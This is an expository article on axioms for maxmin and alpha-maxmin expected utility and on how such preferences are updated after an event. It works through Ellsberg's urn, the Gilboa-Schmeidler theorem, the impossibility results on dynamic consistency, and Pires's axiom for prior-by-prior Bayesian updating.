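# Axioms for maxmin and alpha-maxmin preferences after an event

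## What are maxmin and alpha-maxmin preferences, and what is a preference after an event?

Decision theory under uncertainty studies how an agent ranks options whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. In the standard model, subjective expected utility, the agent has one probability distribution over those facts and ranks each option by its average utility under that distribution. Leonard Savage published the best-known axioms for this model in 1954. When the agent learns something, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and ranks the options under the new one.

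Often the agent has too little information to single out one distribution, a condition that economists call ambiguity. Two widely used models use a set of distributions instead. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent judges an option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under alpha-maxmin expected utility, the agent uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. It is harder to say how such an agent should revise its ranking after learning that an event has happened than it is with one distribution, because there are several competing rules, all of which reduce to Bayes' rule when the set has one member. Decision theorists compare these rules using axioms, which are conditions linking the ranking before the event to the ranking after it.

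### States, acts and mixtures

A state fully describes whatever the agent is unsure about, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In the framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, each outcome is a lottery over prizes with known odds, while the odds of the states are unknown. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it involves risk (known odds) but no ambiguity (unknown odds).

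Acts can be mixed because their outcomes are lotteries. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the mixture wf + (1 − w)g gives f's lottery with probability w and g's lottery with probability 1 − w in each state. Mixing can therefore smooth out differences between states. Acts can also be spliced using an event E, where the act fEg gives what f gives in the states in E and what g gives in all other states.

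### An urn with 90 balls

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The agent first chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, then between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. A losing bet pays nothing.

The people Ellsberg asked very often chose red over black, and then black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. No single probability distribution produces both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and adding yellow to both sides cannot change that order, but the second requires the opposite order. A smaller number of people made the opposite choice in both pairs, which no single distribution can produce either. Some people obeyed Savage's axioms, but a number of those who violated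 them, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after reflection.

Ellsberg also pointed out that the payoffs alone cannot explain the pattern. All four bets have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, so an agent who looked only at those would be indifferent in both pairs. The agent does know something about the colours, however: exactly a third of the balls are red. That leaves the distributions over red, black and yellow in the set

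P = {(1/3, b, 2/3 − b) : b from 0 to 2/3}.

The members of such a set are the agent's priors. Write u for utility and EU(f, p) for the expected utility of act f under prior p. The two rules assign an act these values:

maxmin: V(f) = min of EU(f, p) over p in P

alpha-maxmin: V(f) = alpha × [min of EU(f, p) over p in P] + (1 − alpha) × [max of EU(f, p) over p in P]

Here alpha is a number from 0 to 1 that weighs the worst case, so alpha = 1 gives back maxmin and alpha = 0 gives its optimistic opposite, maxmax. This is the notation of Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, who trace the rule to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1951. (Hurwicz attached the letter to the best case, and readers of the older literature have to watch for this.)

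If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, a lottery that pays $100 with probability q has utility q. The value of any bet on the urn is then the known probability of winning $100 that the agent would find as good as the bet.

| Bet | Expected utility at b | Lowest (maxmin value) | Highest | Alpha-maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 | (1 − alpha) × 2/3 |
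| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 | 1 − alpha × 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A maxmin agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because their lowest probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 0. It also prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, where the lowest probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. These are the choices Ellsberg reported as frequent. The agent makes both because it uses different priors for different bets. It judges black as if the urn held no black balls, and red-or-yellow as if it held no yellow ones. An alpha-maxmin agent makes the same two choices when alpha is above 1/2, is indifferent in both pairs when alpha is exactly 1/2, and makes the opposite choices, like Ellsberg's minority, when alpha is below 1/2.

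The example assumes that the agent's set P contains every composition the urn could have. The theory derives P from the agent's choices, and a maxmin agent who considered only values of b between, say, 0.3 and 0.4 would also choose as the majority did.

### The axioms for maxmin

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, gives the standard axioms that an agent's choices must satisfy for the maxmin formula to describe them. It starts from a ranking of all acts that contains no probabilities or utilities. The journal version numbers the axioms A.1 to A.6.

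- Weak order (A.1). The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive: if f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- Certainty independence (A.2). The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers wf + (1 − w)h to wg + (1 − w)h, for every constant act h and every weight w strictly between 0 and 1. Diluting both acts with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
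- Continuity (A.3). If f is better than g and g better than h, then some mixture of f and h is still better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is still worse than g. No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it overrides everything else.
- Monotonicity (A.4). If in every state the agent finds f's lottery at least as good as g's, it finds f at least as good as g.
- Uncertainty aversion (A.5). If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds any mixture of the two at least as good as either. Hedging never hurts.
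- Non-degeneracy (A.6). The agent is not indifferent among all acts.

Most of these axioms are shared with expected utility. The differences are in A.2 and A.5. Anscombe and Aumann's independence axiom allows h to be any act, and the maxmin agent violates it in the urn example. If the bets on red and on black are each mixed half and half with a constant act worth c, the agent values the mixtures at 1/6 + c/2 and c/2, and so still prefers the one with red. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) uses the same urn but mixes the two bets with the bet on yellow instead. Half red and half yellow has expected utility 1/2 − b/2, which can be as low as 1/6, while half black and half yellow has expected utility 1/3 whatever b is. The agent now prefers the mixture with black, because yellow does well in exactly those compositions of the urn where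 black does badly, and so insures against black's losses but not red's. Independence still holds for constant acts because they cannot insure against anything.

Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves defend the weaker axiom on psychological grounds. They argue that an agent can picture an act mixed with a sure thing more easily than one mixed with an arbitrary act, so mixing with a sure thing is less likely to reverse the agent's preference. The same urn illustrates A.5, because the maxmin agent values the bets on black and on yellow at 0 each but values their even mixture at 1/3.

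Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies A.1 to A.5 if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set P of priors such that f ranks at least as high as g exactly when the minimum of EU(f, p) over P is at least the minimum of EU(g, p) over P. Here u is affine, meaning that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, and P is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The set P is unique exactly when A.6 also holds, because an agent indifferent among all acts fits every set of priors.

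The proof shows where the set comes from. For constant acts, certainty independence is the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which yields u. Every act is indifferent to some constant act, and the utility of that constant act is the act's value. This value depends only on the list x of utilities the act yields across the states, so it can be written I(x). Certainty independence implies that adding the same amount to every entry of x adds that amount to I(x), and that multiplying x by a positive number multiplies I(x) by that number. Uncertainty aversion makes I superadditive, meaning that I(x + y) is at least I(x) + I(y).

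A separating-hyperplane argument then shows that for each list x with positive value, there is a probability distribution under which the expectation of x equals I(x) and the expectation of every other list y is at least I(y). P consists of these distributions together with their averages and limits. Each act has a prior in P that gives it exactly its value, and no prior in P gives it less, so its value is the minimum over P.

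### What remains without uncertainty aversion

A.5 fixes the direction of the agent's attitude to ambiguity, but the evidence for a fixed direction is weak. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) discusses experiments with an urn of unknown composition and up to ten colours. Most subjects prefer a known 50% chance of $10 to a bet that pays $10 if the ball has one of five given colours. But many subjects prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10% chance of the same prize. By symmetry the ten single-colour bets are equally good, and mixing them in equal parts gives a 10% chance of the prize. Uncertainty aversion would make that mixture at least as good as each bet, but these subjects rank it lower.

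An alpha-maxmin agent can make both choices. If its set contains every distribution over the ten colours, a bet on any one colour has lowest expected utility 0 and highest 1, so its value is 1 − alpha. The agent then makes both choices when alpha is between 1/2 and 9/10. But the bet on five colours also has value 1 − alpha with this set, so an agent that prefers it to the bet on one colour must have a smaller set.

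Ghirardato and colleagues call a preference invariant biseparable if it satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion. Its value function I still never falls when utilities rise and responds to added constants and to rescaling as before, but I need not be superadditive. If the agent is always indifferent between two equally good acts and an even mixture of them, I is expected utility with one prior. If the agent always weakly prefers the mixture, the preference is maxmin. The class also includes alpha-maxmin and Choquet expected utility, Schmeidler's model in which the agent has one "probability" whose values need not add up.

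Chandrasekher and colleagues found a formula for the whole class. The agent has a collection of sets of priors and values an act at

V(f) = max over sets Q in the collection of [min of EU(f, p) over p in Q].

They describe this as a game in which Optimism picks a set and Pessimism then picks a prior from it. If the collection has only one set, Optimism has no choice, and the formula is maxmin. For alpha-maxmin, each prior q in P has a corresponding set Q, which contains every average alpha × p + (1 − alpha) × q with p in P. Optimism picks q and Pessimism then picks p, so the outcome is alpha times the worst case plus (1 − alpha) times the best.

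The general class, unlike alpha-maxmin, can describe agents who are averse to ambiguity about some events and attracted to it about others. If an agent considers a bet on an event as good as a known chance p of the same prize, and a bet on the event's complement as good as a known chance q, then 1 − p − q measures the agent's attitude to ambiguity about that event. A positive value indicates aversion and a negative one attraction. Under alpha-maxmin, the value is 2 × alpha − 1 times the gap between the event's highest and lowest probability, which is 2/3 for black in Ellsberg's urn. The sign is therefore the same for every ambiguous event. Chandrasekher and colleagues contrast this with survey evidence that some investors are averse to ambiguity about a foreign stock market and attracted to it about their own.

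Applied economists use alpha-maxmin widely, but Frick and colleagues knew of no fully general axioms on the ranking of acts that distinguish it from other invariant biseparable preferences. Hartmann's 2021 axioms allow a general set of priors but fix the value of alpha in advance. Ghirardato and colleagues had proposed axioms under which P is the set they derive from the comparisons that no mixing can reverse. *The a-MEU Model*, a comment by Eichberger and colleagues, showed that with finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin preference satisfies those axioms only if alpha is 0 or 1.

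### The ranking after an event

Suppose someone looks at the ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent now knows that the true state lies in the event E = {red, black}, and it may rank the bets differently. Its ranking before any announcement is its ex ante preference, and its ranking after learning E is its conditional preference given E. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) treats an agent as a family of such rankings, one for each event it might learn. The ex ante preference is the ranking for the event that contains every state.

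For a single prior p, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event F after E as

p(F given E) = p(F and E) / p(E).

An agent certain that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour would raise the probability of red from 1/3 to 1/2 after hearing "not yellow". The formula requires p(E) to be positive, which may be true for some priors in a set but not others. Frick and colleagues call E non-null when every prior in P gives it positive probability. "Not yellow" is non-null in the urn example, since every prior in P gives red alone probability 1/3. "Black" is not, because the prior with b = 0 gives it probability 0. Pires uses a weaker definition based on preference, under which an event is non-null if the payoffs of acts on that event can affect how the agent ranks them. For a maxmin agent, this means that at least one prior gives the event positive probability, so "black" is non-null too.

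So far nothing ties the members of the family together. Each conditional preference could satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and so have a maxmin representation, with its own set of priors unrelated to P. Pires assumes that every member ranks lotteries the same way, which gives them all the same utility function. For example, learning about the urn does not change how much the agent likes money. The members can then differ only in beliefs, and most of the debate about how to restrict those beliefs concerns two conditions.

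Consequentialism requires that, after the agent learns E, its preferences do not depend on what acts would have paid outside E. Formally, the agent is indifferent after E between fEg and fEh for all acts f, g and h. For example, after the agent learns "not yellow", a bet on red and a bet on red-or-yellow pay the same in both remaining states, so a consequentialist agent must be indifferent between them, even if it valued them differently before.

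Dynamic consistency requires that f be weakly preferred to g after E exactly when fEg is weakly preferred to g ex ante. The acts fEg and g differ only inside E, so choosing fEg over g beforehand amounts to planning to have f in place of g if E occurs. A dynamically consistent agent still wants to follow that plan after E occurs. For example, let E be "not yellow", f the bet on red, and g the bet on black. Neither bet pays on yellow, so fEg is the same as f, and the agent must rank red against black after E just as it did before. An agent with one prior that gives E positive probability satisfies both conditions if it updates by Bayes' rule.

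### What a characterisation theorem establishes

An agent's choices between acts can be observed, at least in principle, but its set of priors and the rule by which it revises that set cannot be observed directly. A characterisation theorem connects them by proving that choices satisfy a list of axioms if and only if they have a stated representation, with a further clause on how far that representation is unique. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does this for one ranking of acts. A characterisation of an update rule does it for a family of rankings, with axioms on each ranking, at least one axiom linking the rankings, and a conclusion about which priors the conditional preference uses.

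If a preference satisfies a set of axioms if and only if it can be represented by a given formula, then a critic of the formula must reject some axiom, and a violation of any axiom rules the formula out. Ghirardato and colleagues show that every invariant biseparable preference can take an alpha-maxmin form in which alpha varies from act to act. But the converse fails, as Chandrasekher and colleagues note, because varying the weights freely can produce a preference that violates monotonicity or certainty independence. A modeller who chooses such weights therefore has to check the axioms separately, whereas the Optimism and Pessimism formula satisfies them for any collection of sets.

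Uniqueness matters even more once the agent learns something, because an instruction such as "apply Bayes' rule to every prior in P" requires knowing P. A maxmin agent's choices determine P, but an alpha-maxmin agent's ex ante choices can fit several pairs of alpha and P, so they may not determine which priors to update.

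## Why does the preference before an event not settle the preference after it?

An agent with one prior needs no separate theory of conditional preference. To find out how it should rank f against g after learning E, it can compare fEh with gEh beforehand. These two acts differ only inside E, and whatever h pays outside E adds the same amount to both expected utilities:

EU(fEh, p) − EU(gEh, p) = sum over states s in E of p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))].

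Dividing the right-hand side by p(E) gives the difference between the expected utilities of f and g under the updated prior, and does not change the sign. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same ranking after E that the agent can infer from its choices beforehand, for any h.

Savage's sure-thing principle, which he took as an axiom, requires that an agent who prefers fEh to gEh also prefer fEk to gEk, for all acts h and k. He then defined the preference between f and g after E as the ex ante preference between fEh and gEh. Siniscalchi observes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this definition is coherent exactly when the principle holds. If the principle fails, two choices of h can produce opposite rankings of f and g after the same event.

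### Opposite answers from one urn

For a maxmin agent facing Ellsberg's urn, the ranking of a bet on red and a bet on black after an event can depend on what the bets pay outside that event. Let E be the event "not yellow". If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent values the bet on red at 1/3 and the bet on black at 0, so red ranks above black after E under Savage's definition. If a yellow ball pays $100 under both bets, the values are 1/3 and 2/3, and the ranking reverses.

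The common payoff fails to cancel because it is worth more to one bet than to the other. It adds 2/3 to the value of the bet on black and nothing to the value of the bet on red, because yellow insures only against black's losses. If a yellow ball instead pays a lottery with chance y of $100, the two values are 1/3 and 2y/3, so the ranking switches at y = 1/2. For an alpha-maxmin agent, the value of the red bet exceeds that of the black bet by

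(2 × alpha − 1) × (1 − 2y) / 3,

which changes sign at the same point unless alpha is exactly 1/2.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, turn the example into a two-stage decision, using an urn of 120 balls in the same proportions. The agent is first told whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on one of the other two colours. In one version a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays the prize. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, both versions offer the same bets on the same states. An agent who considers only those bets and states must therefore choose the same colour in both versions, and so depart from one of Ellsberg's two common choices.

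This holds for any update rule that ignores the payoff on yellow. Prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, gives red a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1 after "not yellow". The lowest probabilities of red and black are 1/3 and 0, so the agent bets on red in both versions. Before the event, it preferred to bet on black in the version where yellow pays.

### The impossibility result

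The conflict does not depend on the maxmin formula. Suppose an agent satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency for an event E, and weakly prefers fEh to gEh ex ante. The two acts coincide outside E, so dynamic consistency requires the same ranking after E. By consequentialism, payoffs outside E no longer matter, so the agent weakly prefers fEk to gEk after E for any act k. By dynamic consistency, the agent must then have this preference ex ante too. The agent therefore obeys the sure-thing principle for E, which the common choices in Ellsberg's example violate when E is "not yellow".

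If both conditions hold for every event, a maxmin agent must have a single prior, provided at least three states can affect its choices. A theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1960 implies that a continuous ranking satisfying the sure-thing principle for every event can be written as a sum with one term for each state. Certainty independence then makes each term proportional to utility, so the sum is an expected utility. With only two states, the principle adds almost nothing, because every uncertain event contains a single state and monotonicity already determines the comparison there.

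Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, assume less about the form of the preference. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, summarises their assumptions as dynamic consistency plus all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle. The Savage axioms they keep require a complete and transitive ranking with at least one strict preference. The agent must rank prizes the same way whatever event occurs, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. It must also be able to divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's payoff on any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

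Such axioms yield a probability by way of the agent's preferences between bets. One event counts as more likely than another if the agent would rather win a prize when the first occurs than when the second does. Consistent updating preserves this order when a third event, disjoint from both, is added to each. Ellsberg's subjects violate this property when yellow is added to red and to black. If events are finely divisible, a likelihood order with this property fits exactly one probability distribution, and the agent must update it by Bayes' rule. This result concerns only beliefs, so an agent can have one distribution without maximising expected utility.

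Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives expected utility and Bayes' rule together from axioms on conditional choice, and gives the first explicit proof of their connection with dynamic consistency in a setting without known probabilities. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) proves a version limited to the events that the agent can learn in a given problem. It assumes consequentialism and that each of these events can affect choice. Dynamic consistency then holds if and only if the ex ante preference obeys the sure-thing principle for these events and the conditional preferences follow Savage's definition. Siniscalchi calls the result a folk theorem, with a first version in Savage's book.

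A modeller who wants to keep ambiguity therefore has to relax something, and the literature contains three main approaches.

- Keep consequentialism and weaken dynamic consistency. Pires's axiom, for example, links the two rankings only for comparisons with a constant act. The agent may then abandon some of its plans.
- Require dynamic consistency only for the events in one fixed partition. This forces the set of priors to be rectangular for that partition. If the partition is "yellow" and "not yellow", it also rules out Ellsberg's common choices.
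- Keep dynamic consistency for every event and drop consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff let the conditional preference depend on the plan already chosen and the options it was chosen from, so that the agent can bet on red in one version of the urn problem and on black in the other.

### Does the conflict discredit ambiguity aversion?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that none of these repairs is acceptable, and that it is a mistake to treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. They think these choices lead to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, and that sets of priors should not be called "beliefs" without a useful notion of updating.

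One of their examples concerns free information. The agent can bet now on red-or-yellow or on black-or-yellow. It can also wait, in which case it wins if the ball is yellow and otherwise bets on red or black after hearing "not yellow". Waiting leads to the same two acts. But an agent who updates prior by prior knows that it would bet on red after the announcement. Waiting is therefore worth 1/3 to it, and it refuses the information because an immediate bet on black-or-yellow is worth 2/3.

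Another example targets agents who give up consequentialism. Before the draw, a risk-neutral agent can pay $3 to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent can bet on red or black to win $10, whether or not it paid. Paying and then betting on black is worth about $3.67, more than the $3.33 from not paying and betting on red. The agent would not pay a fee above $3.33. If it carries out its plans, it bets on black after paying and on red after not paying, even though it cannot recover the fee and the remaining bets are the same either way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see this as sensitivity to a sunk cost.

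Siniscalchi, replying in the same journal issue, accepts the calculations but disputes what they show. The two options in the information example differ in more than information, because an agent who bets now chooses with its ex ante preference, while an agent who waits chooses with its updated one. If the agent could bind itself to a plan, it would be indifferent between betting on black-or-yellow now and waiting with a commitment to bet on black, because both produce the same act. The agent therefore dislikes losing the ability to carry out its preferred plan, rather than the information itself. An agent who can commit never loses by learning more, since it can always commit to ignoring what it learns.

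His variant of the example separates the value of information from the loss of control. Without information, the agent can bet only on red-or-yellow, worth 1/3, or on black alone, worth 0. With information, it can bet on yellow after hearing "yellow" and choose between red and black otherwise. Committing to black in that choice would give it black-or-yellow, worth 2/3, so information has value. Without commitment, the agent will choose red and end up with red-or-yellow, worth 1/3, so the loss of control exactly cancels the gain from information.

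Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker has reason to throw away cigarettes because the craving is a physical fact, whereas an agent who dislikes the consequences of its model of uncertainty can revise the model. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had this opportunity. He argues that decision theorists should study the preferences that survive reflection, and that a critic who objects to these only because they are dynamically inconsistent is expressing a taste. This defence covers agents who endorse both rankings after reflection, but it leaves open how many people would. Siniscalchi concludes that evidence about behaviour over time would be a better guide than further debate about norms.

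Siniscalchi is closer to his opponents on sunk costs. He notes that the fee matters only because it determines which plan is best beforehand. But he finds a related consequence of dropping consequentialism troubling. Suppose the urn is known to hold 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keeps every prior, and the agent still faces ambiguity about red and black. If yellow pays the prize and the agent planned to bet on black, the same rule keeps only the prior that makes all three colours equally probable, and the ambiguity disappears. The agent has received the same information in both cases, so Siniscalchi considers the difference hard to reconcile with the usual view, which goes back to Ellsberg, that ambiguity depends on the quality of the agent's information.

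The critics also explain Ellsberg's choices without giving up Savage's theory. They argue that people learn to distrust bets whose odds someone else could manipulate, and wrongly carry that habit into the laboratory. Siniscalchi doubts that this can explain results found across many countries and age groups, some from experiments designed to exclude such suspicion. In another reply in that issue, Nehring argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on context and may legitimately violate the standard consistency conditions.

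### An agent that foresees its own reversals

If an agent's rankings before and after an event conflict, neither ranking alone determines what the agent will do. Siniscalchi's 2011 paper resolves the conflict with consistent planning, which Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The agent predicts what it will choose at each later point and picks the best plan among those it will follow. The analysis works backwards from the last decisions. If the agent will be indifferent between options later, its earlier preference breaks the tie.

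His main example adds a safe option to the urn problem. The agent can take the safe option, which pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black, or wait until hearing "not yellow" and then bet on one of those colours, which pays 1 if the bet is correct. Both options pay the same if the ball is yellow. With utility equal to the payoff, the maxmin agent's ex ante values are as follows.

| Plan | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
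|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, then bet on black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | 1/6 | 1/2 |

An agent who updates prior by prior will bet on red if it waits. When yellow pays 0, that is also the plan it prefers at the start, so it waits. When yellow pays 1, it would most like to wait and bet on black, but it knows it would bet on red instead. Waiting is therefore worth 1/3 to it, and it takes the safe option, which is worth 1/2. A naive agent would wait, expecting to bet on black, then switch to red and end up with the plan it had ranked last.

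An agent's predictions about its own choices are not directly observable, and earlier authors usually treated consistent planning as a game between successive selves of one person. Siniscalchi instead lets the agent rank whole decision trees, which specify what it can choose at each point and what it will know by then. Under his sophistication axiom, the agent is indifferent now to removing options it will strictly reject later. In the example where yellow pays 1, the agent is indifferent between waiting with both bets available and waiting with only the bet on red, but it strictly prefers waiting with only the bet on black to either. These rankings show, before anyone draws a ball, that the agent expects to choose red.

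The same method recovers the rest of the conditional preference. Siniscalchi adds a sure prize to the options available after E and varies its size. The smallest prize the agent expects to take measures how much it will value the other options after E. So the ex ante ranking of trees can settle the conditional preference, even though the ex ante ranking of acts does not, as long as the agent correctly predicts its own choices. Siniscalchi acknowledges that real agents may not. The axiom must also not apply to ties. If it required indifference to removing options that the agent will find no better than the rest, then under mild additional conditions it would imply the sure-thing principle and so bring back the original impossibility.

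Foresight limits the damage from dynamic inconsistency but does not remove it. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, the agent bets on one of two outcomes, without knowing which is more likely, after seeing a signal that is right with known probability 1 − 2e, for small e. If e = 0.1, committing to follow the signal wins with probability 0.8, and ignoring it wins with probability 0.1 in the worst case. Yet after seeing either signal, an agent who updates prior by prior strictly prefers to bet against it, which wins with probability 0.2. A sophisticated agent, who foresees this, still gains from the information, but only a seventh of what it would gain with commitment. Siniscalchi uses the example to show that such an agent can value information. A critic could also use it against prior-by-prior updating, since the agent knowingly bets against a signal that is right four times in five.

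Consistent planning works with any update rule, so it cannot determine which priors the agent should use after E. Siniscalchi has to add a version of Pires's axiom to get a maxmin agent who updates every prior.

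## Which axiom makes a maxmin agent update every prior?

Pires's axiom requires a maxmin agent to update prior by prior, as long as every prior gives the event positive probability. The axiom restricts only comparisons with a constant act, but for a maxmin agent these comparisons determine the whole conditional preference. Economists also call this rule full Bayesian updating, and statisticians who work with sets of probabilities call it the generalized Bayes rule. Several authors had proposed the rule before Pires derived it from axioms in 2002, and Wang published a separate axiomatisation a year later.

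### The axiom

In Pires's framework, the preference after an event E is maxmin, with the same utility function as before and its own closed, convex set of distributions, D. The agent ignores payoffs outside E, so E has probability 1 under every distribution in D. Without a further axiom, an agent who hears "not yellow" could adopt any closed, convex set of distributions over red and black.

The linking axiom closes this gap. If the agent is indifferent between an act f and a constant act y after E, then it must be indifferent between fEy and y ex ante.

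An intuitive argument for this also implies a requirement that is too strong. If E occurs, fEy gives something as good as y, and if E does not occur, it gives y, so fEy should be as good as y. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, calls this kind of argument contingent reasoning. The same reasoning would make fEh as good as yEh for every other act h. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red would then have to be worth 1 after "not yellow" if a yellow ball pays nothing, and 1/3 if a yellow ball pays $100.

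Pires gives a different reason, which depends on how a maxmin agent chooses its worst case. If the payoff outside E is exactly as good as f is after E, both parts have the same value, so it makes no difference how the worst prior divides probability between E and the rest. Only the relative weights of the states inside E matter, and the agent uses the same weights to judge f once E has occurred. With any other payoff outside E, the agent may pick a prior because it makes E likely or unlikely, so its evaluations of f before and after E can differ.

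Chandrasekher and colleagues state the axiom as C-dynamic consistency, under which the agent weakly prefers f to a constant act y after E exactly when it weakly prefers fEy to y ex ante. Full dynamic consistency requires this equivalence for every act y, not only constant ones.

### Why the axiom forces Bayes' rule on every prior

Let x be the utility of the constant act y that the agent finds as good as f after E. The axiom requires fEy to have ex ante value x as well. With finitely many states, this means

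x = min over p in P of [sum over states s in E of p(s) × u(f(s)) + (1 − p(E)) × x].

The unknown x appears on both sides, so the conditional value of f is a fixed point of this equation. Suppose every prior gives E positive probability, and write EU(f, p given E) for the expected utility of f after Bayes' rule has turned p into p given E. Subtracting x from both sides gives

0 = min over p in P of p(E) × [EU(f, p given E) − x].

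Let m be the lowest value of EU(f, p given E) over all the priors. If x is below m, every bracket is positive, so the minimum is positive. If x is above m, at least one bracket is negative, so the minimum is negative. If x = m, no bracket is negative and at least one is zero, so the minimum is zero. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, x = m, which is the value prior-by-prior updating gives to f.

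The factor p(E) changes the size of a bracket but never its sign, so a prior under which E was very unlikely affects the answer as much as one under which E was nearly certain.

Pires credits Jean-Yves Jaffray with one direction of the theorem. In a 1994 defence of Hurwicz's criterion, Jaffray had shown in effect that an agent who updates every prior satisfies the axiom. The equation also helps with computation, and robust Bayesian statisticians work with the same idea. A conditional expectation is a ratio, which makes it awkward to minimise over a set of priors, but for a fixed x the expression in the equation is linear in p. One can try a value of x, look at the sign of the minimum, and raise or lower x accordingly.

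Conversely, an agent who satisfies the axiom must be updating every prior, which Pires proves with a separation argument. The updated set, which consists of all p given E, is closed and convex, like D, so an act can separate either set from any distribution outside it.

- Suppose the updated set contains a distribution q that is not in D. Then some act f has a lower expected utility under q than under any member of D. The conditional value x of f is the minimum over D, so q gives f less than x. A prior that Bayes' rule turns into q gives fEy an average of that lower number and x, which is also less than x. The agent therefore finds fEy worse than y ex ante, and the axiom fails.
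- Suppose instead that D contains a distribution q that is not in the updated set. Then some act f has a lower expected utility under q than under any member of the updated set. Its conditional value x is at most its expected utility under q, so every prior gives fEy more than x. The agent finds fEy better than y ex ante, and the axiom fails again.

D must therefore equal the updated set.

In Ellsberg's urn, the equation reproduces the values that updating each prior gives after "not yellow". The prior with parameter b gives this event probability 1/3 + b, so the equation for a bet on red is

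x = min over b of [1/3 + (2/3 − b) × x],

which reaches its minimum at b = 2/3 and gives x = 1/3. For a bet on black it is

x = min over b of [b + (2/3 − b) × x],

with its minimum at b = 0, so x = 2x/3 and x = 0. After "not yellow" the agent would therefore accept any sure chance of the prize above 1/3 in place of a bet on red.

### Priors that rule the event out

Bayes' rule is undefined for a prior under which E has probability zero. Such a prior contributes zero to the second form of the equation whatever x is, so the minimum is never positive and every x up to m is a solution. Pires's axiom still ensures that D contains the updated set, but D may be larger. The second half of the separation argument fails because the value of fEy is exactly x under a prior that gives E probability zero.

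D can be much larger. Suppose the agent knows that another urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and that the rest, possibly all the balls, are yellow. Every prior that gives "not yellow" positive probability makes red and black equally probable after it. But an agent who thinks after "not yellow" that red could have any probability from 0 to 1 also satisfies Pires's axiom. This agent then values a bet on red at 0, and the axiom requires only that the bet was also worth 0 ex ante. It was, because the urn might have held only yellow balls.

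Pires accepts that in such cases the ex ante preference does not determine the conditional one, so an observer needs to see choices made after the event. Her framework even allows preferences conditional on events that the agent had considered impossible.

C-dynamic consistency, in the form that Chandrasekher and colleagues use, removes the indeterminacy. For any sure chance c of the prize up to 1/2, the agent finds a bet on red that also pays c on yellow at least as good as c, because no composition of the second urn makes the bet worse than c. By C-dynamic consistency, the agent must still find the bet on red at least as good as c after learning "not yellow", so the bet is worth 1/2. Their theorem requires only that at least one prior in P gives E positive probability. The result agrees with the convention of conditioning every prior that allows the event and leaving out the others, which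 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls standard.

### Reversals and dilation

The agent in Ellsberg's example prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow before the draw, but prefers red to black after learning "not yellow". C-dynamic consistency permits this reversal because neither bet is constant. The axiom ties the later value of red to an act that pays 1/3 on yellow, and the later value of black to an act that pays 0 on yellow. It doesn't constrain the direct comparison between the original bets, which both pay $100 on yellow.

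Another objection is that the agent can learn something true and become less certain about red. Before the announcement, the probability of red was exactly 1/3. Afterwards it could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Statisticians call it dilation when the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever announcement the agent hears. This example is not dilation, because the opposite announcement, "yellow", would have ruled out red.

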